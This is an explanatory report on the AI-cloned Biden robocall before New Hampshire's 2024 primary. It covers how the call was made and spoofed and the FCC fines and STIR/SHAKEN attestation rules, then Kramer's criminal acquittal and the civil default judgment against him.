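# AI impersonation of US political leaders: the Biden robocall and the Wiles and Rubio cases

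## How was the fake Biden call made and sent?

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state got a call or voicemail from what sounded like President Joe Biden, advising them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the fake message, and a New Orleans street magician had turned it into speech with AI software for $150. It was an early and unusually well-documented case of AI impersonation of a US political leader. In 2025 unknown people posed as the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, in messages to politicians, business leaders and foreign ministers.

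Kramer's scheme combined two old telephone practices, robocalling and caller ID spoofing, with a new one, voice cloning. A robocall is an automated phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice message. Caller ID spoofing makes a call display a phone number that is not the caller's own. Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person. A user types text, and the software reads it aloud in that person's voice.

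The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, gives the fullest account of the operation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer $6 million. The agency had subpoenaed emails, texts and company records, and had interviewed Kramer for more than two hours together with the New Hampshire attorney general's office. Kramer never gave a substantive answer to the FCC's charges, so nobody argued the other side before the agency. This matters little for the times, sums and phone numbers, which come from records, but it matters more for the FCC's conclusions about what Kramer intended.

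### A primary the national party did not recognise

At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national governing body, had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the 2024 primary calendar (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The DNC wanted South Carolina to vote first, with New Hampshire and Nevada a few days later. New Hampshire law requires the state to hold the country's first primary, so it voted on 23 January without the DNC's approval. No delegates to the party's convention were at stake (Steinhauser, 2024, *On the trail*).

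Biden kept his name off the ballot and did not campaign. Local supporters ran a write-in campaign for him, asking Democrats to write his name on a ballot that listed his rivals, chief among them Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman. The campaign needed supporters to turn out and know how to cast a write-in vote. A call apparently from Biden himself worked against this effort by telling likely Democratic voters to stay at home.

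New Hampshire also lets voters registered with neither party choose either party's ballot on primary day, as David Scanlan, the state's Secretary of State, explained in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Ep. 2*, a radio interview from the week of the vote. Just before the primary, the state had 344,335 of these undeclared voters and 261,254 registered Democrats, according to figures from Scanlan's office in The Conway Daily Sun. Kramer's script exploited undeclared voters' ability to choose either ballot.

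### The script, the voice and the number

Kramer had decades of campaign experience and owned a firm that specialised in get-out-the-vote work. He had also been paid to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. He said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the robocall, and Phillips denied knowing about it and disavowed it, according to NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine*.

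On Friday 19 January Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that phones lists of people and plays them a client's message, to make roughly 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, the magician, an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter emailed back two versions of the audio at 10:13, 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter the same day in two transfers on Venmo, a payment app.

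The FCC found that Carpenter used software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech tools online. The FCC relied on NBC News's reporting and on an analysis by Pindrop, a voice-security company, which matched the recording to ElevenLabs' text-to-speech engine. In early February, the state attorney general's office was still unable to confirm that ElevenLabs' software was used.

In the recording, the fake Biden complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats and nonpartisan voters into their primary, dismissed this as "malarkey", and urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election". He added that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. The worry about crossing over had some basis, since 10% of Republican primary voters in a survey cited by the Center for Politics (2024) considered themselves Democrats or leaned that way.

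Americans who vote in a primary can vote again in November, and the state attorney general's office reminded people of this the day after the call. Kramer's wording never quite denied it, but suggested that people could save their vote, leaving listeners to conclude that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. The FCC treated that implication as a false statement of fact.

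Biden's voice gave the advice more authority than Kramer's own could have. Kramer told investigators that phone polls get a "tremendous jump" in responses when they use an AI version of a well-known politician's voice. He put in "malarkey" because it was, in his words, Biden's "signature catchphrase" and would get people's attention. The word probably also made flaws in the imitation less noticeable, since listeners already connected it with Biden.

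Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire area code because people in the state are "more likely to pick up" for one. He also wanted a number linked to the write-in campaign, so he searched the Federal Election Commission filings of the campaign's super PAC (a political spending committee) and took its treasurer's number. The FCC withheld the treasurer's name, but *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* (Ramer and Swenson, 2024) identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The phone account was in her spouse's name, which at least one recipient saw on the screen. To anyone who recognised the name, the call would have seemed to come from the household of someone organising votes for Biden.

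The last deceptive element was an instruction to call Sullivan's number to be removed from the calling list. Voice Broadcasting added this sentence at the end of the recording, with Kramer's permission, and it was the only one not in the cloned voice. Federal rules require prerecorded calls to identify the caller and give a number, so such a line makes a call look routine. The instruction sent complaints to Sullivan's personal phone, but Sullivan had no connection with the list and could not remove anyone from it. Kramer told investigators that supplying this number was "a deliberate move by me".

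### Placing the calls

On Saturday, Kramer emailed Voice Broadcasting a file of names and phone numbers titled "New Hampshire DEM FEB 2020 Presidential voters", which suggests a list from the previous presidential primary. He sent the audio about half an hour later, and on Sunday he supplied the number to display on caller ID. He told the company to start the calls at 6:15 on Sunday evening, finish by 8:45, and play the message both to people who picked up and to answering machines.

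Kramer's calls reached voters through several companies. Voice Broadcasting took the order and used the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas company under the same ownership and control. Life passed the calls to originating providers, the phone companies that first put a call onto the public telephone network. Lingo Telecom, also of Texas, was the originating provider for some of the calls and later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC. Kramer has said the companies did not know what he was doing.

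Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m., finishing an hour and a half before Kramer's deadline. If it began on schedule, it placed close to 170 calls a minute.

Life's figure of 9,581 is preferable to the other published counts because Life gave it in response to a federal subpoena about calls that ran on its own equipment. The call-blocking service Nomorobo first estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. In a statement that Main reported for CNN in *Former consultant for Dean Phillips’ campaign admits to role*, Kramer mentioned 5,000 likely Democratic voters. He may have been counting people while Life counted calls, but the FCC did not try to reconcile the two figures.

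### How the scheme came apart

Sullivan's phone rang at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were scheduled to start. A man said he had just received a political call from her number. Sullivan told him she had not called him and thought little of it. By about eight o'clock, while she was out at dinner, ten more calls had come in from numbers she did not know. She called one back and reached a woman who said President Biden had called her and wanted her own name taken off the list. Sullivan left the restaurant to work on correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

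The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office issued a public warning the same day. *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) said that the voice appeared to be artificial and that voters should disregard the message entirely. The White House press secretary also confirmed that the call was fake. These corrections were public before the polls opened on Tuesday, but nobody knows how many of the people who got the call also heard them.

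Investigators meanwhile traced the calls back to their source. Each phone company that carries a call can identify the company that handed it over, so the Industry Traceback Group, which the phone industry runs for this purpose, asks each one in turn. Lingo named Life as its customer. On 6 February, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office identified Life and a man named Walter Monk as the source in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), and said it was still looking into whether anyone else had directed them. Life's answer to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, and the FCC relies on it to identify Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client. Federal investigators therefore seem to have had his name about two weeks before the public did.

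Carpenter made his story public on 23 February, when he told it to NBC News. He said he had thought Kramer was working for Biden. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he told the Associated Press. Kramer then admitted responsibility. The FCC dates the admission to 26 February, when Kramer was giving interviews, but Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024) reports that he made a statement to NBC on 25 February.

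### Kramer's motive

Kramer has given the same explanation since. He said he had grown worried that campaigns would misuse AI while regulators did nothing, and had made a New Year's resolution to act. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that the robocall was a "wake-up call" and had generated $5 million worth of media coverage for about $500. In a radio interview, he compared himself to a tester who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. At his trial in June 2025, he told the jury that this was to be "my one good deed this year", and the jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. The League of Women Voters also sued him.

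Some of the evidence fits this. Kramer told investigators that he chose Sullivan's number partly for her media contacts, and because he knew she "would blow it up". Someone who only wanted to keep Democrats at home would have had good reason to avoid the number most likely to expose the scheme within minutes.

Even if Kramer wanted the call to make news, the record suggests that he did not want to admit his role in it. At 10:28 on the Monday morning, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story and the word "shhhhhhh". Carpenter told the AP, in an interview that CKOM carried, that he called Kramer at once and found him treating the matter lightly. In a declaration for the civil suit, Carpenter also said Kramer told him that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed. The reported request to delete their emails is weaker evidence. The FCC took it from NBC's interview with Carpenter and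 cited no record of its own, and Kramer himself gave the agency emails between the two men in March, in response to its subpoena.

Accused of hiding his role, Kramer said he had planned to speak up after the South Carolina primary in late February, but Carpenter disclosed it first. The published record contains no evidence of that plan except his own statement. His demonstration of what AI can do would have worked just as well if he had announced it on Monday morning, when the news was already out and there was still a full day to tell voters the truth. His plan doesn't explain why he instead said nothing until well after the election, which shows that, whatever else he wanted, he was willing to let people act on the false message.

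### The result and the effect on turnout

Biden won easily, with 79,100 write-in votes to Phillips's 24,377, according to the election database of NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio network. Biden's total was about 64% of the 123,996 votes cast. Kramer has cited the wide margin as a sign that the call suppressed no votes, but a candidate can win by a wide margin even if some of his supporters stay home.

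Turnout is more relevant to whether the call kept people from voting. Scanlan had forecast 88,000 Democratic ballots, and the actual total was about 40% higher. In the radio interview, he said he did not think the call had a major impact, citing the success of the write-in campaign. But he gave this opinion days after the vote, and a forecast that proved too low cannot show how many people would have voted without the call.

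Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the calls' effect on turnout. They could have lowered it by at most about 7%, if each of the 9,581 calls had reached a different person who was going to vote and all of those people had stayed home. Biden beat Phillips by nearly 55,000 votes, so the calls themselves could not have changed the winner. The true effect was surely far smaller, because many calls must have gone to voicemail, to people who had no plans to vote or to people who did not believe them.

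Kramer's list of names went to the FCC with Life's records, and New Hampshire poll workers cross each voter's name off a checklist. A researcher with access to both could probably make a proper estimate of the call's effect on turnout by comparing the people on the list with similar Democrats whom Voice Broadcasting never called.

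## What did the federal regulator punish, and how did it set the fines?

The FCC fined Kramer for making thousands of phones display Kathy Sullivan's number with the intent to defraud and cause harm, which violates the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The FCC did not need to know whether his call kept any voters at home. The act does not mention cloned voices and would have applied equally if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

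The publicity made the charge easy to miss. When the FCC (2024) proposed the fine in May 2024, it put the "Biden deepfake" in its headline and the charge, "apparent spoofing violations", further down.

### The separate ruling on AI voices

The FCC dealt with cloned voices under a different law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", mostly by requiring the consent of the person called. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that these words cover human-sounding voices generated by AI. Cloning a voice remained legal. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said the ruling also gave state attorneys general the right to seek damages from robocallers who used AI voices.

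The FCC probably could have charged Kramer under this law too, because his message was "prerecorded" regardless of whose voice it used. In 2023 the agency used the same law to fine John Burkman and Jacob Wohl $5,134,000 for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020, according to a commissioner's statement attached to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo Telecom. The FCC did not explain why it chose the caller ID law for Kramer. One likely reason is that it had to prove only that the number was false and what Kramer intended by using it, without examining who had consented to the calls.

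The FCC still treated the cloned voice as evidence of his intent and cited his misuse of AI as one reason for a heavier fine.

In October 2026, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, before the midterm elections, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

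### Knowledge and intent

To establish a violation, the FCC had to show that the caller ID information was misleading or inaccurate, that Kramer knew this, and that he intended to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Any one of those intentions is enough. The FCC found that he intended both to defraud and to cause harm.

It was easy to show that Kramer knew the caller ID was false, because he had looked up Sullivan's number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to display it. He didn't place the calls himself, but the FCC's rule also covers people who indirectly cause false caller ID to be displayed. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that someone can count as the caller without dialling if he was closely enough involved in getting the call made. Kramer had given Voice Broadcasting all its instructions, including when to start the calls.

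To assess intent to defraud, the FCC drew on the five elements of ordinary fraud: a false statement, its importance to the matter at hand, knowledge that it is false, intent to deceive, and a victim who acts on it. The agency dropped the last element because the Act forbids sending false caller ID *with the intent* to defraud, so the offence is complete once the call goes out, even if it deceives nobody. The FCC therefore did not need to find a voter who had believed the message and stayed at home. It had taken the same view of the law in spoofing cases in 2021 and 2023.

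The FCC identified three falsehoods: that Biden had recorded the message, that voters had to "save" their vote for November, and that calling Sullivan's number would take people off the call list. It reasoned that Kramer knew all three were false because he had commissioned the voice, written the script and worked in politics for decades.

Some of the agency's evidence that Kramer intended to deceive is weak. A month after the calls, he told a television station that new rules would protect "those same people who thought they were duped", and the agency treated this as an admission. The remark shows how he thought people felt by then, but not what he intended when the calls were made. The choice of voice and number is much stronger evidence.

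Kramer claimed that he wanted to warn the country about AI, but he must still have meant to deceive voters about whose voice it was. A demonstration that AI can fool voters works only if some of them believe the voice is Biden's. He can more plausibly deny that he wanted them to lose their votes. He told investigators that anyone offended by the call would "probably have more motivation to vote". But he never made this argument to the FCC, because he did not respond to its charges.

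The finding on harm to Sullivan is the hardest for Kramer to dispute because it doesn't depend on what any voter believed. The FCC has long counted unwanted return calls to the owner of a spoofed number as harm. Kramer knew they would come. He told investigators that automated calls always get a response, and that when he displays a campaign's number he asks for "a line that isn't going to get tied up". For the Biden robocall, he displayed Sullivan's mobile number without asking her.

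### The $6 million calculation

The FCC started from $1,000 for each spoofed call, its usual rate in cases of mass spoofing. It doubled this to $2,000 because it judged that Kramer's conduct was intentional and egregious and had caused substantial harm. Then it multiplied by the calls its staff had verified:

3,000 calls × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

The verified calls were those confirmed to have displayed Sullivan's number. At the same rate of $2,000 per call, Kramer's fine for all 9,581 calls would have been $19,162,000. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call, or about $42 million for the 3,000 verified calls. The actual fine works out to about $626 for each call that went out.

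The FCC said it counted only some of the calls because checking every call can take a long time in some schemes, and a fine on a sample can be large enough to punish and deter. Neither reason explains why it counted 3,000. These calls all displayed one number and went out on one evening, so checking the rest can't have been very hard. The agency seems to have had a suitable total fine in mind and verified enough calls to reach it.

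The doubling also rests partly on Kramer's conduct being intentional. That does little to set him apart from other spoofers who violate this Act, because a violation requires intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something. His interference with an election is a better reason for a heavier fine.

### How phone companies vouch for a number

Kramer's false number should have met an obstacle. Since 30 June 2021 the FCC has required phone companies, with some exceptions, to use STIR/SHAKEN on the parts of their networks that carry calls by internet protocol. Under this system, companies digitally sign calls to say how far they can vouch for the number displayed. It works in five steps:

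1. A customer passes a call to the originating provider, along with the number it wants to display.
2. The originating provider considers what it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses an attestation level.
3. It attaches a signed record of the number and the level to the data that sets up the call. To sign, it needs a digital certificate, which companies get through a body that the industry runs.
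4. The signed record travels with the call through any companies in between.
5. The company that serves the person being called checks the signature. It can then use the level, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

| Attestation level | What the signing company vouches for |
| --- | --- |
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
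| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, as often happens with calls from abroad |

The signature shows which company vouched for a call but not whether that company checked anything first, so the company receiving the call can't tell an A-level attestation made with checks from one made without them.

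### Lingo's 3,978 signatures

Lingo, based in Michigan with operations in Dallas, put 3,978 of Kramer's calls onto the network, according to the FCC. That is about 42% of the total. Lingo signed them all at level A, although its customer, Life Corporation, had no connection with Sullivan's number. Under the definitions above, the calls qualified for level B at most.

Lingo gave the FCC two explanations. On 20 February 2024 it said that the switch carrying Life's calls had "inadvertently" signed them at level A. Five weeks later, in answer to a subpoena, it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page tick-box form dated 2 July 2021, two days after STIR/SHAKEN became compulsory. Life certified in the form that it would identify its customers and had a verified association with whatever numbers they used. Lingo signed all of Life's calls at level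 A based on that form.

These explanations are hard to reconcile, because one describes an accident and the other a policy. The FCC said it could not tell which was accurate, but that Lingo had apparently broken the rules either way.

On 15 May, about a week before the commissioners voted on the case, Lingo told the FCC that it had in fact given an A to 13,235 calls from Life that displayed Sullivan's number. The agency had no time to check this figure and did not use it to set the fine. The figure is odd because it is larger than the 9,581 calls that Life reported for all providers together. Lingo may have counted failed or repeated attempts that Life left out, or one company's records may be wrong. The FCC still used 9,581 when it fined Kramer in September.

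The uncertainty makes it hard to say how much Lingo's signatures mattered. The FCC argued that with proper checks Lingo would probably have discovered the hoax and prevented its consequences. But according to the figures the agency relied on, more than 5,600 of the calls reached the network through other companies, and a B-level signature would not have automatically stopped the rest. The FCC's more modest claim, that an A-level signature made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged, is much easier to accept.

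### The proposed fine and the settlement

The FCC had never fined a company for wrong attestations, so it used the rate of $1,000 per call from its spoofing cases. Staff had verified 2,000 of Lingo's calls, which gave a proposed fine of $2 million. At the same rate, the fine for all 3,978 calls would have been just under $4 million. The agency doubled the rate for Kramer but not for Lingo.

On 6 February, the regulator had already ordered Lingo to stop putting illegal robocalls onto the network. It told all other US phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to act within 48 hours. This threat was more immediate than a fine and could be worse, because Lingo's business depends on passing calls to other companies.

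Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed sum. It also agreed to check more thoroughly who its customers are and who supplies their calls, and to follow strict procedures for authenticating caller ID. Lingo had separately told the FCC that it would review its attestations every quarter.

### Did Lingo have fair warning?

Two of the five commissioners backed the case against Lingo with reservations. Brendan Carr warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", by which he meant punishing companies for breaching duties the FCC had not yet written down. He agreed that Kramer had apparently broken the law and promised to keep an open mind about Lingo.

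Nathan Simington went further, arguing that Lingo had probably complied with industry standards, which the FCC had adopted in place of detailed rules of its own. He objected that the agency had never told companies a customer's written assurance was insufficient until it proposed this fine. Companies still did not know what to do instead, including whether they needed new contracts with every customer and what those contracts should say. Simington accepted that an urgent case might justify proceeding this way, but wanted the FCC to start writing clear rules at once.

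The majority answered that the standard already requires the signing company to have "established a verified association" between the customer and the number. A separate FCC rule requires phone companies to take effective steps to keep illegal callers off their networks. Lingo had an argument, because the standard lists a "business agreement" as one way to establish that a customer may use a number. But Lingo's form was a promise about every number a customer might ever use, which hardly verifies any of them. It named no number, and Life signed it two and a half years before Kramer picked Sullivan's.

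So I think the FCC was right about Lingo, and Simington was right about everyone else.

Other phone companies could learn from the case that a blanket form is not enough. They could not learn what would be enough, because the settlement came before the commissioners had to decide.

### The dispute over fines without a jury

Simington also dissented from Kramer's fine in September 2024. The published order records his vote but includes no statement from him. The likeliest reason is that he was opposing all FCC fines at the time, so his vote probably had little to do with Kramer. Weeks earlier, he had opposed a $3.3 million fine on broadcasters over toy advertisements during a children's programme, writing that he was "obligated to dissent from any decision purporting to impose a monetary forfeiture" until the FCC had worked out the limits of its powers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme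 Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024). Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024) noted that he did not dispute the facts of that case. Radio World reported that he also dissented from proposed fines for pirate radio.

His doubts came from *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2024. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not impose civil penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in such cases. Kramer's case was similar in that the FCC also fines people without a jury and had relied on the traditional elements of fraud.

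Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the FCC's fines were constitutional. One threw out a $57 million fine on the phone company AT&T, while two others upheld fines on its competitors. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, but its reasoning leaves the agency with less power than the result suggests. The Court found the fines constitutional because nobody has to pay them unless the Justice Department sues and wins. The FCC can't seize property, charge interest or hold an unpaid fine against someone in its other proceedings. The Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case afresh, before a jury if the defendant wants one.

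Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about juries. He dissented because he thought the companies should get their money back, since they had paid believing they had to. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more people may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues.

### Has Kramer paid?

The court did not discuss Kramer, but its reasoning should apply to him because the FCC used the same procedure to fine him. The FCC gave him 30 days to pay and warned that it might refer the case to the Justice Department if he didn't. There appears to be no public report that he has paid, that the FCC has referred the case or that the department has sued.

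The FCC cannot itself make Kramer pay, although Rosenworcel told robocallers when she announced the fine that "we will find you and you will pay". The Justice Department would have to sue him, and it has until late September 2029 to do so. It would have to weigh the cost of a trial against its chances of winning and of collecting $6 million from one political consultant. Kramer's acquittal on the state's criminal charges might discourage it from suing, although a civil case requires less proof and this one would depend on the false number.

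## Why was Kramer acquitted at trial but held liable in a civil suit?

Kramer contested the criminal charges at trial, where New Hampshire prosecutors failed to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that he had broken two election laws. He never answered the civil suit, so a federal court took the plaintiffs' account as true and found him liable under a different set of laws.

### The state's charges

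In May 2024 the state charged Kramer with 13 counts of voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). It brought one count of each charge for each of 13 voters who had received the call.

The felony charges were for voter suppression, and each carried up to seven years in prison. The New Hampshire General Court's statute, *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, forbids "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" by deceptive or misleading means. Because an attempt is enough, prosecutors had to prove that Kramer was trying to prevent or deter people from voting, but not that anyone had stayed home.

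Impersonating a candidate was a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail per count. The New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, which dates from 2003, applies to a person who places a phone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". That wording fits a caller who pretends to be the candidate. Kramer had neither dialled nor spoken, so the state also alleged that he was legally responsible for what others had done.

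Only 22 of the 26 counts reached the jury. The 13 voters lived in four counties: five in Rockingham, three each in Belknap and Grafton, and two in Merrimack. The Belknap Superior Court docket for *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024) lists four cases from other counties as consolidated with Belknap's and two more only as cross-references. Those two were probably the Merrimack cases, since that county's two voters account for four counts, exactly the number missing. No one appears to have explained publicly what happened to them.

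### The trial

Prosecutors wanted to stop Kramer from arguing that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the DNC had not approved it. Judge Elizabeth Leonard refused in March 2025, ruling that what the DNC had done, and how Kramer saw it, had a bearing on why he arranged the call and what he meant it to do. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had held its presidential primary as the law defines it, but they did not have to accept this.

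The trial opened on 5 June 2025. Brendan O'Donnell, for the state, called the robocall a "brazen attack" on the primary and argued that Kramer had known it was wrong (Ramer, *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*). Kramer had used his father's account to pay the magician and had invented a client's name in an email to one of the companies that sent the calls. The defence said the message never told anyone not to vote, but the first half dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted this. Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call, asked, "How else would one take it?"

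Kathy Sullivan, the former state party chair whose number Kramer had used, testified on 11 June. She said Kramer had phoned her months after the primary to explain that he wanted to expose the dangers of AI, but she did not believe him.

Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, tried to direct the jury's anger at the DNC. He said that the national party, not Kramer, had attacked New Hampshire's primary, and that the robocall was Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on that. He called David Scanlan, the secretary of state, as a defence witness. Litterst's *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial* reports that Scanlan said the primary is designed to elect convention delegates and the national party decides whether to accept them. His testimony helped the defence, but it also helped the prosecution because it described an election with a legal purpose. The DNC later dropped its threat not to seat the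 state's delegates.

Kramer testified the same day as Sullivan. He repeated that the call was a warning about AI and said he had not been trying to influence an election because he did not consider the primary a real one. He had no regrets, and when Reid asked whether he had done anything illegal, he answered, "I'm positive I did not", according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*.

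The two parts of this defence are reasonably consistent, since someone who wanted to demonstrate a dangerous technology might well choose a vote that he thought did not count. But the people he called had no reason to share his view of the primary, and the voter suppression law makes no exception for elections that a political party does not recognise.

### The verdict

On 13 June the jury found Kramer not guilty on all 22 counts. John Formella, New Hampshire's attorney general, thanked the jurors and said his office was still committed to enforcing election laws, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reported. The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's $6 million fine, which Kramer had already told the Associated Press he would not pay.

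Ramer wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence about the straw poll and Biden's candidacy. This is an inference, because juries do not give reasons for their verdicts.

The acquittals on the impersonation counts are easier to explain. Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary, and a juror could reasonably have doubted whether the 2003 law covered him or applied to a recording. Reid also argued that the message never gave Biden's name, but that argument is weak because the voice and the catchphrase were chosen to identify him.

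On the voter suppression charges, there was strong evidence that Kramer deceived voters but weaker evidence that he meant to keep them from voting. A juror could accept that he had tricked people about who was calling and still doubt that he wanted them to stay at home, particularly since he had routed the complaints to someone he expected to raise the alarm. Other jurors may have decided that the primary wasn't a real election, or may have been angrier at the DNC than at Kramer. Any of these could explain the verdict, even if no juror believed Kramer's account of his "one good deed".

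### The League of Women Voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a civic group that encourages people to vote, had sued in federal court on 14 March 2024, together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters, James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich. Each voter had received the call at home on a landline, realised it was not from Biden, and voted anyway. The plaintiffs made four claims.

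| Law | What it forbids | The plaintiffs' complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing people over voting, or trying to | The call suggested that voting in the primary would cost people their vote in November |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calling homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent, with some exemptions | The voters had not agreed to the call |
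| State law on prerecorded political messages | Failing to say within 30 seconds whom the message is for and who paid | The call said neither |
| State law on the origin of campaign calls | Knowingly misrepresenting where a campaign call comes from | The call used Biden's voice and Sullivan's number |

The Voting Rights Act claim was the most contentious. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting, the companies Kramer used to send the calls, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the message was at most misinformation and threatened nobody. Judge Steven McAuliffe of the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused on 26 March 2025. In the court's *Order* (2025), he reasoned that a threat need not be violent, and that listeners could take "save your vote" as a warning that voting in the primary would weaken or cancel their vote in November.

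McAuliffe also counted as a threat the line that voting on Tuesday would help elect Trump. This is much less convincing, since campaigns routinely tell people that voting the wrong way will help the other side. He drew on New York rulings about robocalls by Jacob Wohl, one of the two men the FCC had fined over calls in 2020. Those calls had warned of legal and financial trouble for people who voted by mail, which is closer to what most people would call intimidation.

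The companies' other main argument was that nobody had been harmed, because the three voters had seen through the call. McAuliffe answered that a "clumsy and unsuccessful" attempt to suppress someone's vote is still an attempt. He found the League's own right to sue a closer question, because an organisation cannot gain that right just by spending money to oppose something. He decided that the League could sue because the calls had directly interfered with its core work of advising voters and fighting voter suppression.

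Lingo, the phone company that had put some of the calls onto the network, left the case on the day of that ruling. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) permanently ended the claims against it, with no costs or fees to any party, and disclosed no other terms.

Life and Voice Broadcasting settled publicly through the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), which McAuliffe signed on 23 May. They acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" but paid no damages under the judgment. They promised to obtain a signed statement for every number a client wants to display, to have an employee listen to each recording before any calls go out, and to drop and report clients who spoof numbers or threaten voters. The court can punish a breach as contempt. The effect of listening to recordings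 will depend on who does it, because Voice Broadcasting added a sentence to Kramer's recording in 2024 and still sent it out.

### Judgment without a defence

Kramer never responded to the suit and apparently tried to avoid receiving the court papers. Ramer (2024), in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls creator makes first court appearance*, reported that at Kramer's first appearance in the criminal case, Reid argued against cash bail by saying that his client had never missed a court date. Less than three months later, the federal court recorded Kramer as in default. He also did not attend its hearing on 9 September 2025.

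A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who does not respond to a lawsuit. Such a defendant concedes the facts alleged in the complaint, but a judge may still check whether those facts amount to a violation of the law. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc made that check in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), dated 17 October, and recommended judgment against Kramer on all four claims. Kramer did not object within the 14 days allowed, and McAuliffe (2025) approved the recommendation in *Order* on 20 November.

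Each of the three voters won $500 under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and $1,000 under each of the state laws. Saint-Marc tripled the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly:

($500 + $1,000 + $1,000) × 3 = $7,500

That makes $22,500 in all, plus interest. The Voting Rights Act claim added nothing to it.

Saint-Marc relied on the FCC's findings to show that Kramer had acted knowingly, and Kramer had not contested those findings either. The Belknap County jury was therefore the only body that heard him defend himself before deciding.

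The court also issued a permanent nationwide injunction against Kramer. It bars him from deceptive robocall schemes that intimidate voters, from automated election calls that attribute statements to someone without their consent, and from displaying false caller ID on election calls. It also requires him to identify who is behind any prerecorded political message and who paid for it. The plaintiffs also asked for a general order to obey the relevant laws, but Saint-Marc considered that too vague to enforce fairly.

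The injunction shows how much Kramer's absence helped the plaintiffs. According to the League of Women Voters, the court had earlier denied them a temporary injunction, partly because it found they were not in danger of irreparable harm. Saint-Marc now took their allegations as true and found that they were in danger, citing Kramer's attitude as a sign that he would repeat his conduct.

### Could Kramer have won the civil case?

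Kramer's acquittal did not rule out civil liability, because a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The difference between the laws probably mattered more than the difference in the standard of proof. The state robocall laws apply regardless of whether the DNC recognised the primary or Biden was a candidate in it. The call did not say who had paid for it and displayed Sullivan's number, and Kramer had admitted to organising it.

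Kramer would have had a better argument under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which lets political campaigns play recorded messages to landlines without consent. Life and Voice Broadcasting made this argument, but McAuliffe did not decide whether the exemption covered the fake Biden call. He pointed out that even exempt calls must include a working way to opt out, which Sullivan's personal phone did not provide.

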